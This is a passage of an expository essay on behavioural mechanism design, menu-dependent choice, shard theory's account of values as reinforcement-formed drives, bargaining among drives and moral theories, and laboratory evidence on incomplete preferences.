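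De Clippel's best application is a support group. Suppose three people agree that salad is the best lunch in the long run, followed by pizza and then a burger, but they crave them in the reverse order. Each can resist one tempting option but not two, so each chooses salad over pizza or over a burger, but takes pizza when all three are available. If they vote on the full menu, they get pizza.

The mechanism puts each person in charge of one lunch. Each person names a number for their lunch, and the lunch with the highest number wins, with a fixed rule for ties. Whatever the others do, a person can get at most two lunches, their own or the one that would win otherwise. Everyone can follow the long-term goal when choosing between only two options. If pizza is winning, the person in charge of salad chooses salad over pizza by naming a higher number. Once salad is winning, nobody wants to replace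 it.

The same method works for larger groups and menus if the numbers of temptations each member can resist add up to at least the number of options. The designer needs to know how many temptations each person can resist, but not which lunch is the long-term goal.

However, many goals cannot be achieved. If the possible choice patterns are varied enough, any rule that always selects a single efficient outcome, and can select at least three different ones, has a kind of dictator. That person gets an option whenever they would choose it from every set containing it. Menu dependence loosens this restriction slightly. In de Clippel's example of a hiring committee, a mechanism can let one member decide unless decoy candidates sway that member's choice, in which case a second member decides.

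De Clippel also proposes a stricter definition of efficiency, because no mechanism can guarantee Bernheim and Rangel's. An outcome x is efficient if each person has a set from which they would choose x, and these sets together include every available option. So for every alternative, at least one person would choose x from a set that includes that alternative.

The two standards give different results for a group that chooses among options labelled a to z. Everyone picks the letter that comes first in the alphabet, except that one person picks z from any pair containing it. Option z is efficient by Bernheim and Rangel's standard, because that person has chosen it over each of the others. It isn't efficient by de Clippel's, because that person picks z only when there is at most one alternative, and nobody else picks it over anything. De Clippel's stricter standard seems better here. But de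 Clippel concedes that someone who believes people have true preferences and overlook some options may reject it, since people aren't really free to choose an option they haven't noticed.

### When everyone agrees on the decoy's winner

Consistency is necessary for a mechanism to work, but it isn't enough. De Clippel's main result about when a goal is achievable also requires that any option everyone would choose from the full menu be a right outcome.

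Korpela, Lombardi and Zachariassen (2026), in *Behavioral implementation by individual-based rights structures*, argue that this fails for the people the theory is meant to cover. Three friends are choosing among an expensive restaurant, a moderate one and a cheap one. Each would pick the expensive one over either of the others, but the compromise effect leads all three to pick the moderate one from the full list. The condition would then require the moderate one, even if they all like the expensive one best.

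Korpela and colleagues design rights instead of messages. These rights specify who may replace the current outcome, and with what. For the three friends, the rights could let one friend switch from any restaurant to one of the other two, and let a second friend switch to the remaining one, so nobody ever chooses among all three at once. If the current choice is the moderate or the cheap restaurant, whoever can switch to the expensive one will, and nobody will then want to switch away from it.

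Korpela and colleagues use such rights in an example where two people tend to stick with the status quo when they see every option, and prove that no ordinary mechanism would work there. They also find a necessary and sufficient condition for such rights to secure a goal. It keeps consistency but replaces the requirement about unanimous choices with the requirement that someone always wants to move away from any outcome that appears in the rules but is never right.

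This solves the technical problem, but the designer must still decide that the friends' choices from pairs are the ones to trust. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would leave the expensive and moderate restaurants unranked.

### When people know only their own choices

In de Clippel's model, participants know how everyone else chooses. Barlo and Dalkıran (2022), in *Behavioral Implementation under Incomplete Information*, extend the theory to people who each have private information. The outcome of a person's message then depends on information they don't have, so they choose among plans that give an outcome for each thing the others might know. In equilibrium, each person's message depends only on their own information and leads to the plan they would choose from those their messages could produce.

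The test for a goal therefore changes. The set of plans open to a person can't depend on that person's own information. Each person must choose the right plan from that set when the others are truthful. If some combination of false reports would produce a wrong result, at least one person must want to deviate from those reports.

If people have stable rankings and some mechanism has an equilibrium with the desired results, then a mechanism that just asks people for their information has one too. Barlo and Dalkıran confirm an earlier finding that this standard simplification, the revelation principle, need not hold when choices depend on the menu.

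The hiring example shows why. Suppose some applicants choose as Ben does and others always take the pay package when they can. A mediator wants to give the holiday package to the first kind and the pay package to the second. If she only asks applicants which kind they are, they are in effect choosing between those two packages, and everyone gives the answer that leads to the pay package. If she also allows an answer that leads to the winter package, each applicant picks the package she intended for them, even though nobody gives that extra answer.

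So an employer can use the same decoy to serve its own interests, and a mediator can use it to carry out her plan. Whether the mediator's use is more respectable depends on her reasons for thinking that Ben should have the holiday package.

Barlo and Dalkıran also assume that everyone knows how each kind of person would choose among these plans, which is hard to believe when people choose in unusual ways. They partly address this with a stricter equilibrium, in which nobody would want to change their message even after learning everything the others know. People then don't need to estimate how likely the others are to have various kinds of information. But the argument for this equilibrium links choices among plans to choices among sure outcomes, and Barlo and Dalkıran warn that this link can produce contradictions when choices depend on the menu.

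### When the parties can act together

Real negotiators can usually talk to each other and change their plans jointly. *Behavioral strong implementation* (Hayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by requiring an equilibrium to survive joint moves as well as individual ones. An equilibrium fails if some group can agree on another outcome and each member, given some set of options that the group can reach together, would choose that outcome and reject the current one. Each member's set must include whatever that member could reach alone.

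This makes the lunch mechanism fail. Each person alone can reach only two of the lunches, but the three people together can reach all of them. When all three lunches are available, each person picks pizza, so they agree to abandon the salad. Hayashi and colleagues show that no other mechanism avoids the problem if any of the three lunches might turn out to be the long-term goal.

Joint moves can also help. Suppose Ann and Ben must choose one of four venues for a conference, and Ben picks at random if he has to consider more than three. The aim is to drop Ben's least favourite venue and reach an efficient choice among the rest. Ann names a shortlist of two, and Ben names a venue. If Ben's venue is on the shortlist, they go there. Otherwise they cancel the conference, which both consider the worst result.

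If Ann and Ben each act alone, they can get stuck even when both prefer a venue that isn't on the shortlist. If only Ann puts it on the list in place of Ben's venue, or only Ben names it, the conference is cancelled. If they can talk, Ann can propose that they switch together. Ben then considers three venues, which he can handle, and accepts. Hayashi and colleagues prove that no mechanism can achieve this aim if people only ever act alone.

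Their equilibrium comes with its own idea of efficiency. An outcome x is behaviourally efficient if each person has a starting set from which they choose x, and no way of enlarging those sets leads everyone to choose the same alternative and reject x. This standard gives a different verdict on Ann's three packages:

| | Pay | Holiday | Winter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Efficient | Efficient | Inefficient |
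| de Clippel | Efficient | Efficient | Inefficient |
| Hayashi and colleagues | Inefficient | Efficient | Inefficient |

The pay package fails the last test because any set from which Ben chooses it can be expanded to include all three packages, and from those three he and Ann both choose the holiday package. If only the pay and holiday packages existed, both would pass. So by adding a third package that neither of them wants, Ann has made the holiday package, her favourite, the only efficient one.

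Hayashi and colleagues say their standard extends the Pareto principle "only in a technical sense", because choices may not reveal what is truly efficient. The standard identifies which agreements would survive if the parties could talk and saw the whole menu, so Ben has reason to care who chooses the options on it.

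## Parties made of several drives

Ben's choice between more pay and more holiday shifted with the packages on the list, and it could also shift with his situation. He might agree on Monday to work the following Saturday, then no longer want to on Saturday morning, even though the terms are the same. One explanation is that he has several drives. A drive is a part of an agent that pushes its behaviour in one direction when certain situations activate it. If so, Ann needs to know whether her deal is only with the drive that was active on Monday or with all of them.

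### How reinforcement might form drives

The AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed a theory of this kind, shard theory, in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, describes their view that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that form through reward and become active in particular contexts. If seeing a friend smile is rewarding, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke.

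Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, an overview of the research programme, describes the process with a baby and a lollipop:

1. The baby moves more or less at random and eventually gets a lollipop into his mouth.
2. The sugar triggers an inborn reward circuit, which strengthens whatever his brain was computing shortly before.
3. When he next sees a bright red disc, the same computations are more likely to run, and he reaches for it.
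4. Computations that work link up with others. If crying brings the lollipop within reach, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching.

The reward circuit is crude and also strengthens many things that only tend to accompany the reward, so the baby ends up with many overlapping drives instead of a single goal. At first a drive is little more than a reflex, but Udell expects the larger ones to use a detailed model of the world and anticipate consequences.

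Pope and Turner describe the way drives combine as a kind of bidding. Udell makes the stronger claim that drives negotiate. In one of Udell's examples, a student turns down the best-paid law career because it would make her more selfish. On Udell's account, her other drives steer her away from the job while they can still outvote the selfish one. But a single utility function that covers her future character as well as her income would lead to the same choice, so the example doesn't show that her drives negotiated.

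Even the bidding is hard to pin down. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* complains that shard theory has no way of attaching numbers to its concepts, and offers a toy model with two drives, one for eating doughnuts and one for staying thin. The surroundings determine how many bids each drive has:

| In view | Doughnut drive | Thinness drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A doughnut in this room | 10 | 1 |
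| A doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| A mirror in this room | 1 | 10 |

The model doesn't specify whether to add or multiply the bids when several objects are present. Suppose there is a mirror in this room and a doughnut in each of two neighbouring rooms. If both doughnuts count in full, the doughnut drive loses by 11 bids to 12 when the bids are added, but wins by 25 to 10 when they are multiplied.

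Shard theory partly fits what is known about people. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?*, finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, a well-studied kind of learning, but that the theory doesn't address top-down influences in the brain. Udell admitted that it has no good explanation for why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, and expected the programme would probably fail.

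### Evidence from maze-solving networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues looked for drives in an artificial neural network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

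Mini and colleagues examined a network's choices in about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. Guessing every time that the network would reach the cheese was right in 71.4 percent of mazes. A prediction based on three distances was right in 82.4 percent, so the network's choice depended partly on the layout.

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after allowing for the number of steps along the path, which supports shard theory. If the network were only trading off the cheese against the effort of getting there, the straight-line distance shouldn't matter. It looks more as if nearby cheese activates a tendency to go to it.

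The researchers also found signs of this tendency inside the network. In one layer, 11 of 128 grids of numbers tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced those grids with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place. Changing one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the network to a new location, although some locations were much harder to target.

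Mini and colleagues could also weaken the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner at the same time. The two tendencies are therefore at least partly separate, and an outsider can change one without undoing a change to the other. But the network would behave in much the same way if the two pulls simply added up and the stronger one won, so none of this is evidence of negotiation.

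Later work suggests that an agent trained on different goals need not end up with conflicting preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most were trained in two stages, usually with a different target in each. Brown and Young then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

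The first stage of training still influenced the agents after the second, even when the two targets shared no features. When the targets shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of training could significantly change the agents' final preferences. This supports shard theory's claim that values depend on the history of reinforcement.

Yet the preferences were mostly consistent. By giving each object a single score, Brown and Young correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of held-out pairs. An outsider could therefore treat such an agent as having one ranking and some randomness. But the test couldn't detect menu dependence, because each maze contained only two objects, and combining the results of 100 mazes per pair could have hidden an effect like that of distance on the cheese-seeking network.

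### Two criteria and one choice

We can model inner bargaining exactly without knowing how the drives work. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) assumes a person has two criteria, such as price and quality, and that each criterion ranks all the options without ties. An option's score on a criterion is the number of available options it beats. Each option therefore has two scores, and the person picks the option whose lower score is highest.

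Suppose the first criterion ranks three options a, b, c, from best to worst, and the second ranks them c, b, a. Option a beats two options on the first criterion but none on the second, and c does the reverse. Option b beats one on each, so b wins.

Now remove b, which leaves a and c tied, and add an option d. Both criteria rank d below a, but only the second ranks it below c. The first criterion's order is then a, d, c, and the second's is c, a, d:

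| Available | Scores of a | Scores of b | Scores of c | Scores of d | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | | b |
| a, c | 1 and 0 | | 0 and 1 | | a or c |
| a, c, d | 2 and 1 | | 0 and 2 | 1 and 0 | a |

The first row shows the compromise effect, and the last two show the attraction effect. Nobody would choose option d, but when it is present, option a gains a point on the criterion where a was weak.

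De Clippel and Eliaz show that five axioms lead to this rule:

- Efficiency: the person never chooses an option if another available option is better on both criteria.
- Attraction: if a new option is worse on both criteria than at least one of the current choices, the person keeps exactly those current choices that beat it on both.
- No better compromise: if the person would choose either of two options, no available option lies between them on both criteria.
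- Removing an alternative: if an option disappears and it wasn't the only choice, at least one of the original choices is still a choice.
- Symmetry: if two options are both choices and removing some third option would eliminate one of them, then removing some third option would eliminate the other.

The proof also assumes that the options' names don't matter, that the two criteria count equally, and that only the criteria's rankings of the available options matter. No other rule satisfies all these conditions. For example, adding the two scores satisfies every condition except "no better compromise". In the first row of the table, all three options would have a total of 2, so b would lose its advantage.

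Because the rule uses only rankings, it can choose odd compromises. Say a scores 100 points for price and 1 for quality, while c scores 1 and 100. The rule picks b whether b has 50 points for each or only 2. De Clippel and Eliaz suggest a variant that measures how far ahead an option is and also gives some weight to its higher score. If the lower score gets three quarters of the weight, b needs more than about 41 points on each criterion to win. This is more sensible, but it requires cardinal information about the criteria.

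### The same rule between two people

The two criteria could also belong to two people, in which case the rule is what Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour named fallback bargaining in 2001. If Ann's ranking is a, b, c and Ben's is c, b, a, they move down their rankings together and agree on b in the second round. Delecroix's cooperative parties did much the same, but their rankings could have ties and gaps.

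Selfish bargainers can reach the same result. De Clippel and Eliaz cite a game that Nejat Anbarci studied in 2006, in which two people take turns proposing an option. If the other person rejects the proposal, that option is eliminated, and the last remaining option wins. If Ann opens with a, Ben rejects it and proposes c, which Ann rejects, leaving b. Ann could also open with b, and Ben would accept because if he rejected it, he would have to propose a or c next, and Ann could make sure she got a.

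Like Delecroix's protocol, fallback bargaining has no disagreement point, and adding an option can change its result. So if a and c are tied, Ann has a reason to add d to the list, even though neither person would choose d.

### Bargaining among moral theories

Whether someone *should* settle an inner conflict by bargaining is a separate question. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider a person who isn't sure which moral theory is correct. They treat each theory as a party, and the person maximizes the weighted Nash product, where each theory's weight is the person's confidence in it.

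The main alternative is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. The person multiplies each theory's rating of an act by their confidence in the theory, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. This requires putting the theories' ratings on a common scale. Nash's formula doesn't need one, and it gives the same answer if someone splits one theory into two identical ones and divides their confidence between them.

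Bargaining between moral theories requires a disagreement point, the outcome if negotiations fail, but moral theories don't literally negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, none of which is clearly right, including the worst result for each theory, a lottery that lets each theory decide with a probability equal to the person's confidence in it, and doing nothing.

The answer can also depend on how the person divides up their decisions. In one of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a fixed sum either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal confidence in two theories:

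| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kill one, give to extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, give to extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, give to homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, give to homeless people | −10 | 10 |

The theories conflict on each decision, and if Jenny considers the two separately, Nash's formula gives a coin toss both times. The four combinations are then equally likely, so the average rating is 0 on both theories. If she considers the decisions together, the formula selects letting two die and giving to extinction risk, which is rated 9 on both theories. De Clippel and Eliaz's rule has the same problem, since it gives ties when the decisions are separate and a clear winner when Jenny combines them.

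Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives the better combination either way, provided that the common scale stays fixed. One way to set the scale is to equalize the spread of the theories' ratings over the available options. But if Jenny did that separately for each decision, she would again have two ties.

Suppose James can't decide between two charities because one theory favours fighting poverty and another favours helping animals. Many people in his position would want to split the money. If the amount of good is proportional to the money, the Nash approach can support a split, while maximizing expected choiceworthiness supports one only when it ties with funding either charity alone. But the Nash approach rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving everything to one charity as highly as the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object to this, because they doubt that people who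 want to split the money would find the coin toss just as good.

The Nash approach is somewhat better at preventing a theory the person barely believes from dictating the decision by assigning it enormous stakes, but such a theory can still prevail. Suppose James has 99 percent confidence in theory 1, under which the gap between its second choice and disagreement is 1,000 times the gap between its first and second choices. Under theory 2, theory 1's first choice is as bad as disagreement. The formula then selects theory 2's favourite, because theory 1 has so much to lose from disagreement.

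Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judge the bargaining approach worse overall than at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Their objections apply only partly to drives. A person's drives may have a real disagreement point, namely what the person does when no drive gives way. And it is normal for a deal between separate parties to depend on which issues they negotiate together. But the bargaining approach assumes that every party ranks gambles by expected utility, which seems too strong an assumption for a drive that began as a reflex. De Clippel and Eliaz's rule requires only a ranking from each criterion.

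### Can inner bargaining explain any behaviour?

If an observer can invent as many drives as they like, the theory may fit any behavior and so predict nothing. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* proposes a reasonable test for an account of an agent's drives. The account fails if no consistent rule linking situations to the drives' bids predicts what the agent does. It also fails if the rule just lists the agent's move in every situation.

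The same danger exists in formal models. De Clippel and Eliaz report a result by Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen, who studied many rules for combining the preferences of several selves. For a wide class of these rules, a model with enough selves can fit any pattern of choices.

De Clippel and Eliaz's own model rules out some patterns of choice. If someone always picks x over y when only those two are available, then in the model x is better on both criteria. Ben always picks the pay package over the holiday package when offered those two alone, so he should never choose the holiday package when the pay package is also on offer. But he does choose it when Ann adds the winter package. The model would fit him only if he had no settled choice between the first two, like the buyers who split evenly between the two cheaper cameras. It also doesn't fit the traveller whose choices between hotels run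 in a circle.

Some less obvious patterns of choice also cannot come from a pair of rankings. Suppose a person would take either option from any pair among a, b, c and d. They choose b from a, b and c, so b must lie between a and c. They choose d from a, b and d, so d must lie between a and b. That puts the options in the order a, d, b, c on one criterion and in the reverse order on the other. The person should therefore choose b from b, c and d. If they choose d, no pair of rankings can explain their behaviour.

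De Clippel and Eliaz prove that when the model fits, a person's choices determine both rankings, except for which ranking belongs to which criterion and a few differences that never affect the outcome. Their rule excludes some patterns of choice even with more than two criteria.

A model with two bargaining parties may fit a person's choices well even if the person doesn't contain two such parties. They might simply avoid any option that does badly on either criterion. This makes little difference to a negotiator who only wants to predict the person's choices. It matters more to one who wants to know whether a deal benefits the person, because two rankings may summarize someone's choices without being two things they care about.

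### Do drives merge into one utility function?

When drives obstruct each other, all of them can end up less satisfied. Someone who alternates between strict dieting and binge eating may get neither the pleasure of food nor good health, and a moderate rule could serve both aims better. Udell argues that drives that negotiated perfectly would together act roughly like an agent with one blended utility function. Similar reasoning was behind the contract between the two friends sharing a pizza, and it suggests that a party with conflicting drives has a reason to settle the conflict.

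How far this process goes depends on the drives. A simple drive that responds to the sight of a doughnut can't bargain over a diet, although a more sophisticated drive may learn to keep the person away from doughnuts. New rewards can create or strengthen drives after the others have settled on a rule. If the drives can bargain, the weights in the blended function depend on how strong each drive was when they bargained, so the same drives could merge into many different blended functions.

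Even a perfect agreement among drives might not cover every situation. In Udell's account, drives look for a common policy that gives each of them what it favours in the situations that activate it. The policy leaves other situations open, because no drive has a stake in them. Udell compares this with the search for a moral theory that matches all of our intuitions. If an outsider proposes something unfamiliar, the party may be unable to rank it, even though its drives no longer conflict about anything familiar.

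Brown and Young's agents had nearly consistent preferences after ordinary training, and there is no sign that bargaining produced those preferences. This suggests that a party can have something close to a single ranking even if its drives never made a deal.

### Does a deal bind the drives that were inactive?

Suppose Ann offers Ben $100 to work on Saturday, and his work is worth $120 to her. On Monday, while paying his bills, he values having the day off at $60, so he accepts. On Saturday morning, a drive to rest is active and he values the day off at $150, so he would rather stay in bed.

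If nothing enforces the deal, Ben stays at home. Ann can foresee this, so the offer is little use to either of them. If he has to pay a penalty of more than $50 for not turning up, he will go to work. Ann then gains $20, while Ben gains $40 by Monday's valuation and loses $50 by Saturday's. No price Ann would accept satisfies both of his valuations, because he would need at least $150 and she will pay no more than $120.

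There is a good case for treating the deal as binding. If Ben could cancel whenever his mood changed, nobody could rely on him, and he would miss out on agreements that all his drives favour. The kind of common policy Udell describes restrains each drive somewhat in return for restraint on the others. The drive to rest might lose out this Saturday but gain when Ben keeps a promise to take a holiday.

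On the other hand, Ann can choose when to ask. Udell describes a drinker who usually avoids bars but gives in when something reminds him of alcohol. If every agreement were binding, a seller could wait for that moment and hold him to whatever he signed. His consent would be real, but it would come from the drive that his other drives usually keep in check.

Ann could instead ask Ben to confirm the deal on a lazy weekend morning before it takes effect. This would protect him from being bound by a choice he made at a weak moment, but it would also give each drive a veto, and the $100 deal would fail. Requiring confirmation works like the cautious rule for parties with incomplete preferences.

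A broader deal may avoid the problem. Suppose Ann also offers Ben the following Wednesday off, which costs her $10. On Monday, he cares only about the money, so he still expects to gain $40. On Saturday, he values the extra day off at $70, so working now leaves him $20 better off than staying in bed. Ann gains $10. Combining two issues makes the deal a gain under every valuation, much as it did for Jenny.

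This solution works only if the drive active on Saturday responds to the prospect of a free Wednesday. If it responds only to the warm bed, Ben will stay there unless something else holds him to his word. People can bind themselves with deposits, deadlines or promises to friends. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* says that people certainly have such commitment devices, but suggests that present-day reinforcement-learning agents may not be advanced enough to have them.

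## How far people fit bargaining theory

Ben's trouble with gambles, packages and Saturdays is a made-up example. Economists have studied how common such trouble is by looking for options that real people cannot compare and by watching pairs of people bargain.

Incomparable options are hard to detect because a person who has to choose always picks something. The pick could reflect a preference, a tie or an inability to compare the options, and ties are common. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them pick more than one item from each. Anyone who picked a whole menu could end up with a random item from it, which would leave them no worse off if the items were equally good. 100 people behaved like utility maximizers by a fairly generous standard, which allowed up to 15 of the 50 choices not to fit. Of those, 83 percent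 had at least one tie between different items. Counting every hesitation as an inability to compare would therefore misclassify many ties.

### Paying to wait

Suppose someone can have either a lottery ticket or a sum of cash. They can choose now and get a small bonus, or wait a week and choose without it. Someone who is indifferent between the ticket and the cash should choose now, since either one with the bonus is better than both without it, but someone who can't compare them may prefer to wait.

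Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used this design and found that preferences were "significantly incomplete". People were still generally risk-averse once the analysis allowed for gaps. But someone with complete preferences might also wait because they like to keep their options open, for example if they expect to know next week whether they need the cash. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that the experiment reveals gaps only if we assume a link between gaps and this liking for flexibility.

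In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues report two experiments in which participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose every time, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person, who then made a final choice from it, and one person in four won the headset. Winners who had deferred paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who switched from an earlier choice paid £4 or £6. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for deferral, because they could pick either headset and stick with it.

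Of the 154 people who could defer, 35 percent did so at least once, and those who did deferred on almost half of the menus. The option to defer also seems to have made the remaining choices more consistent:

| | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 57% | 71% |
| Most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| Least decisive third | 47% | 78% |

The figures are the shares of people whose headset choices never contradicted each other. A personality questionnaire measured decisiveness. The option to defer made almost no difference to the share among decisive people but a large difference among indecisive ones, as we would expect if forced choices hide gaps in people's preferences.

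The evidence is harder to interpret than the table suggests. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred even when the menu contained a single headset, so they had nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them, although the main results were stronger with them included. Participants in that experiment could also try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. That can't explain the second experiment, where people deferred about as often but couldn't try anything.

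Practice may also explain part of the difference. People who had to choose became more consistent over time, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 14 percentage points to 8 if we ignore everyone's first five choices. Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that deferral alone isn't enough to show that someone's preferences are incomplete. A model in which people choose only when they prefer one headset to all the others fit 81 percent of the deferrers better than a complete ranking did, but it fit only 30 percent of them perfectly.

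### Leaving the choice to chance

Cettolin and Riedl looked for gaps in people's rankings without letting them postpone a choice. Participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. The first urn held a known mixture of red and black balls, and the second held 100 balls in an unknown mixture. In each of 21 decisions, participants could pick either urn or let a fair random device pick for them. The mixture in the first urn changed by five balls from one decision to the next.

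Someone with a single estimate of the chance of winning from the unknown urn can be indifferent in at most one of these decisions, because the next change of five balls makes one urn better. Someone who thinks that chance is anywhere from 35 to 55 percent may be unable to compare the urns in several decisions in a row. About half of the participants left the choice to chance more than once. They don't seem to have been careless, because hardly anyone did this when Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment.

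But people may also like to mix. If Ann fears that the unknown urn contains almost no balls of her colour, and also hopes that it contains many, a coin toss between the urns limits how badly she can do. She could then rank every option, with the coin toss at the top. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore ran a second experiment in which, as Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it, people could pay a small amount to mix. Someone who likes mixing has a reason to pay that someone who can't compare the urns lacks. Among those who mixed repeatedly, half never paid and about a third always did. If about half of people mix repeatedly, roughly a quarter of people seem to have gaps in their rankings, though some of them may have liked mixing, but not enough to pay the fee.

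In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) tried to separate ties, hedging and gaps without relying on a fee. Their 218 participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could split the bet in any proportion. Participants also compared a bet on each shape with lotteries whose chance of winning ran from 0 to 100 percent. They could report a single chance of winning at which they would switch from the bet to the lottery, or a range of chances over which they wanted a coin toss to decide.

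Suppose someone reports a range of 45 to 55 percent for both shapes. At the top of the range, they choose an even mix of a 55 percent lottery and a bet on the left shape over the lottery alone, and they do the same for the right shape. If they mix in order to hedge, they should also like the average of these two mixtures at least as much as the lottery. But that average wins with a chance of only 52.5 percent, whichever shape is larger. Ordinary hedging therefore can't explain their answers. (The test that Halevy and colleagues use makes weaker assumptions than this argument, so it gives hedging more benefit of the doubt.)

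Participants divided their bets in 63 percent of rounds. Halevy and colleagues could explain 32 percent of these rounds by ties and 38 percent by hedging. Neither could explain the remaining 30 percent, which is about a fifth of all rounds. A few of those may be mistakes, because in some of them the person reported no range. But a person with gaps can give answers that look like hedging, so gaps could account for a larger share.

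The most interesting comparison is between a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles. The areas were almost the same in both cases, and people were about equally good at picking the larger shape, with 58 percent right for the squares and 55 percent for the rectangles. Yet their doubts took different forms:

| | Squares | Rectangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 50 percent for both shapes | 50% | 18% |
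| A range for at least one shape | 32% | 54% |

Squares differ only in side length, while one rectangle can be taller and the other wider. The extra dimension seems to have turned pairs that people would have judged equal into pairs they could not rank. Most real negotiations are more like the rectangles because they involve more than one dimension, such as pay and holidays or lives and pain relief.

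### Saying "I don't know"

The simplest method is to ask people whether they can rank two options. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) gave 639 people 50 comparisons between gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $9 if it wasn't a verb and $11 if it was, and another paid $14 if it wasn't and $2 if it was. For each pair, people could say that they preferred one gamble, that they ranked the two exactly the same, or that they didn't know.

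It is hard to reward participants for honestly answering "I don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would use their answers to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and that they would receive the gamble it predicted. The algorithm would ignore any "I don't know" answers, so participants who guessed instead risked giving it false information.

At least one "I don't know" came from 39 percent of people, but this was the answer in only about 3 percent of comparisons. Even those who used it did so for about 3 of their 50 pairs on average, and the most uncertain person did so for 17. Several checks suggest that they were not just reporting ties under another name:

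- When a gamble appeared beside an exact copy of itself, 93 percent of people said the two were the same and less than 1 percent said they didn't know.
- People reported ties between gambles with fairly similar payoffs and gaps between gambles with very different ones.
- In a separate group of 200 people, who saw some gambles with hidden payoffs or needlessly complicated formulas, 76 percent said "I don't know" at least once.

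The method depends on people trusting an algorithm they know little about. Halevy and colleagues object that honesty isn't always in a participant's interest, and that someone who strictly prefers a coin toss can't get the algorithm to toss one. Nielsen and Rigotti concede that they can't rule out misunderstanding. But when they asked participants who had never said "I don't know" for their reason, 91 percent said they always preferred one gamble, and less than 1 percent said they distrusted the algorithm.

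Participants also faced the same 50 pairs without the options of a tie or "I don't know". In 14 percent of the cases where they had stated a clear preference, they now chose the other gamble. If each reversal counts as a hidden gap in preferences, 98 percent of people have incomplete preferences. That figure is doubtful because people also misclick, lose concentration and change their minds. But it has some support, because the pairs on which many people reversed themselves were mostly the same pairs on which others said "I don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles.

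Unclear odds were not the main cause of the gaps. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 percent reported a gap, compared with 43 percent of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants the exact odds, 37 percent reported one. This suggests that many people are unsure how much risk they want to take, which is what Nash's theory measures. These results could be consistent with Cettolin and Riedl's finding that people rarely left the choice to chance more than once when they knew the odds. If gaps turn up in 3 percent of comparisons, most people would not meet two of them in a list of 21.

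### How common the gaps are

The results depend heavily on what counts as a gap:

| | Sign of a gap | People who showed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Paying to defer | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Saying "I don't know" | 39% |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Leaving several choices to chance | About half |
| Halevy and colleagues | Answers that neither ties nor hedging explain | 73% |

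These shares count people who showed the sign at least once (more than once in Cettolin and Riedl), so they are a poor guide to how often a gap would disrupt a particular negotiation. A third or more of people seem to have some gaps, even among simple options, but most people can compare most pairs.

Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell whether people's choices fit an incomplete ranking. Cajueiro and Ribeiro, in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, study cases where a researcher can't choose which menus people face, as with records of real purchases or negotiations. Testing the fit is then computationally hard and may even require an infinite amount of data.

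If the pattern in Nielsen and Rigotti's data carries over to bargaining, gaps in people's rankings should matter most when someone compares a deal with walking away. Taking a job in a distant city, for example, differs from staying put in many respects at once, and that comparison determines whether the deal counts as a gain. Gaps should matter least when negotiators are haggling over the last dollar, because the offers are so similar.

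### What pairs of people agree on

Bargaining experiments usually pay people in money, which makes gaps in their rankings less likely because they can easily rank the deals by their own earnings. The experiments test whether people who can rank the deals this way choose the ones that the axioms recommend.

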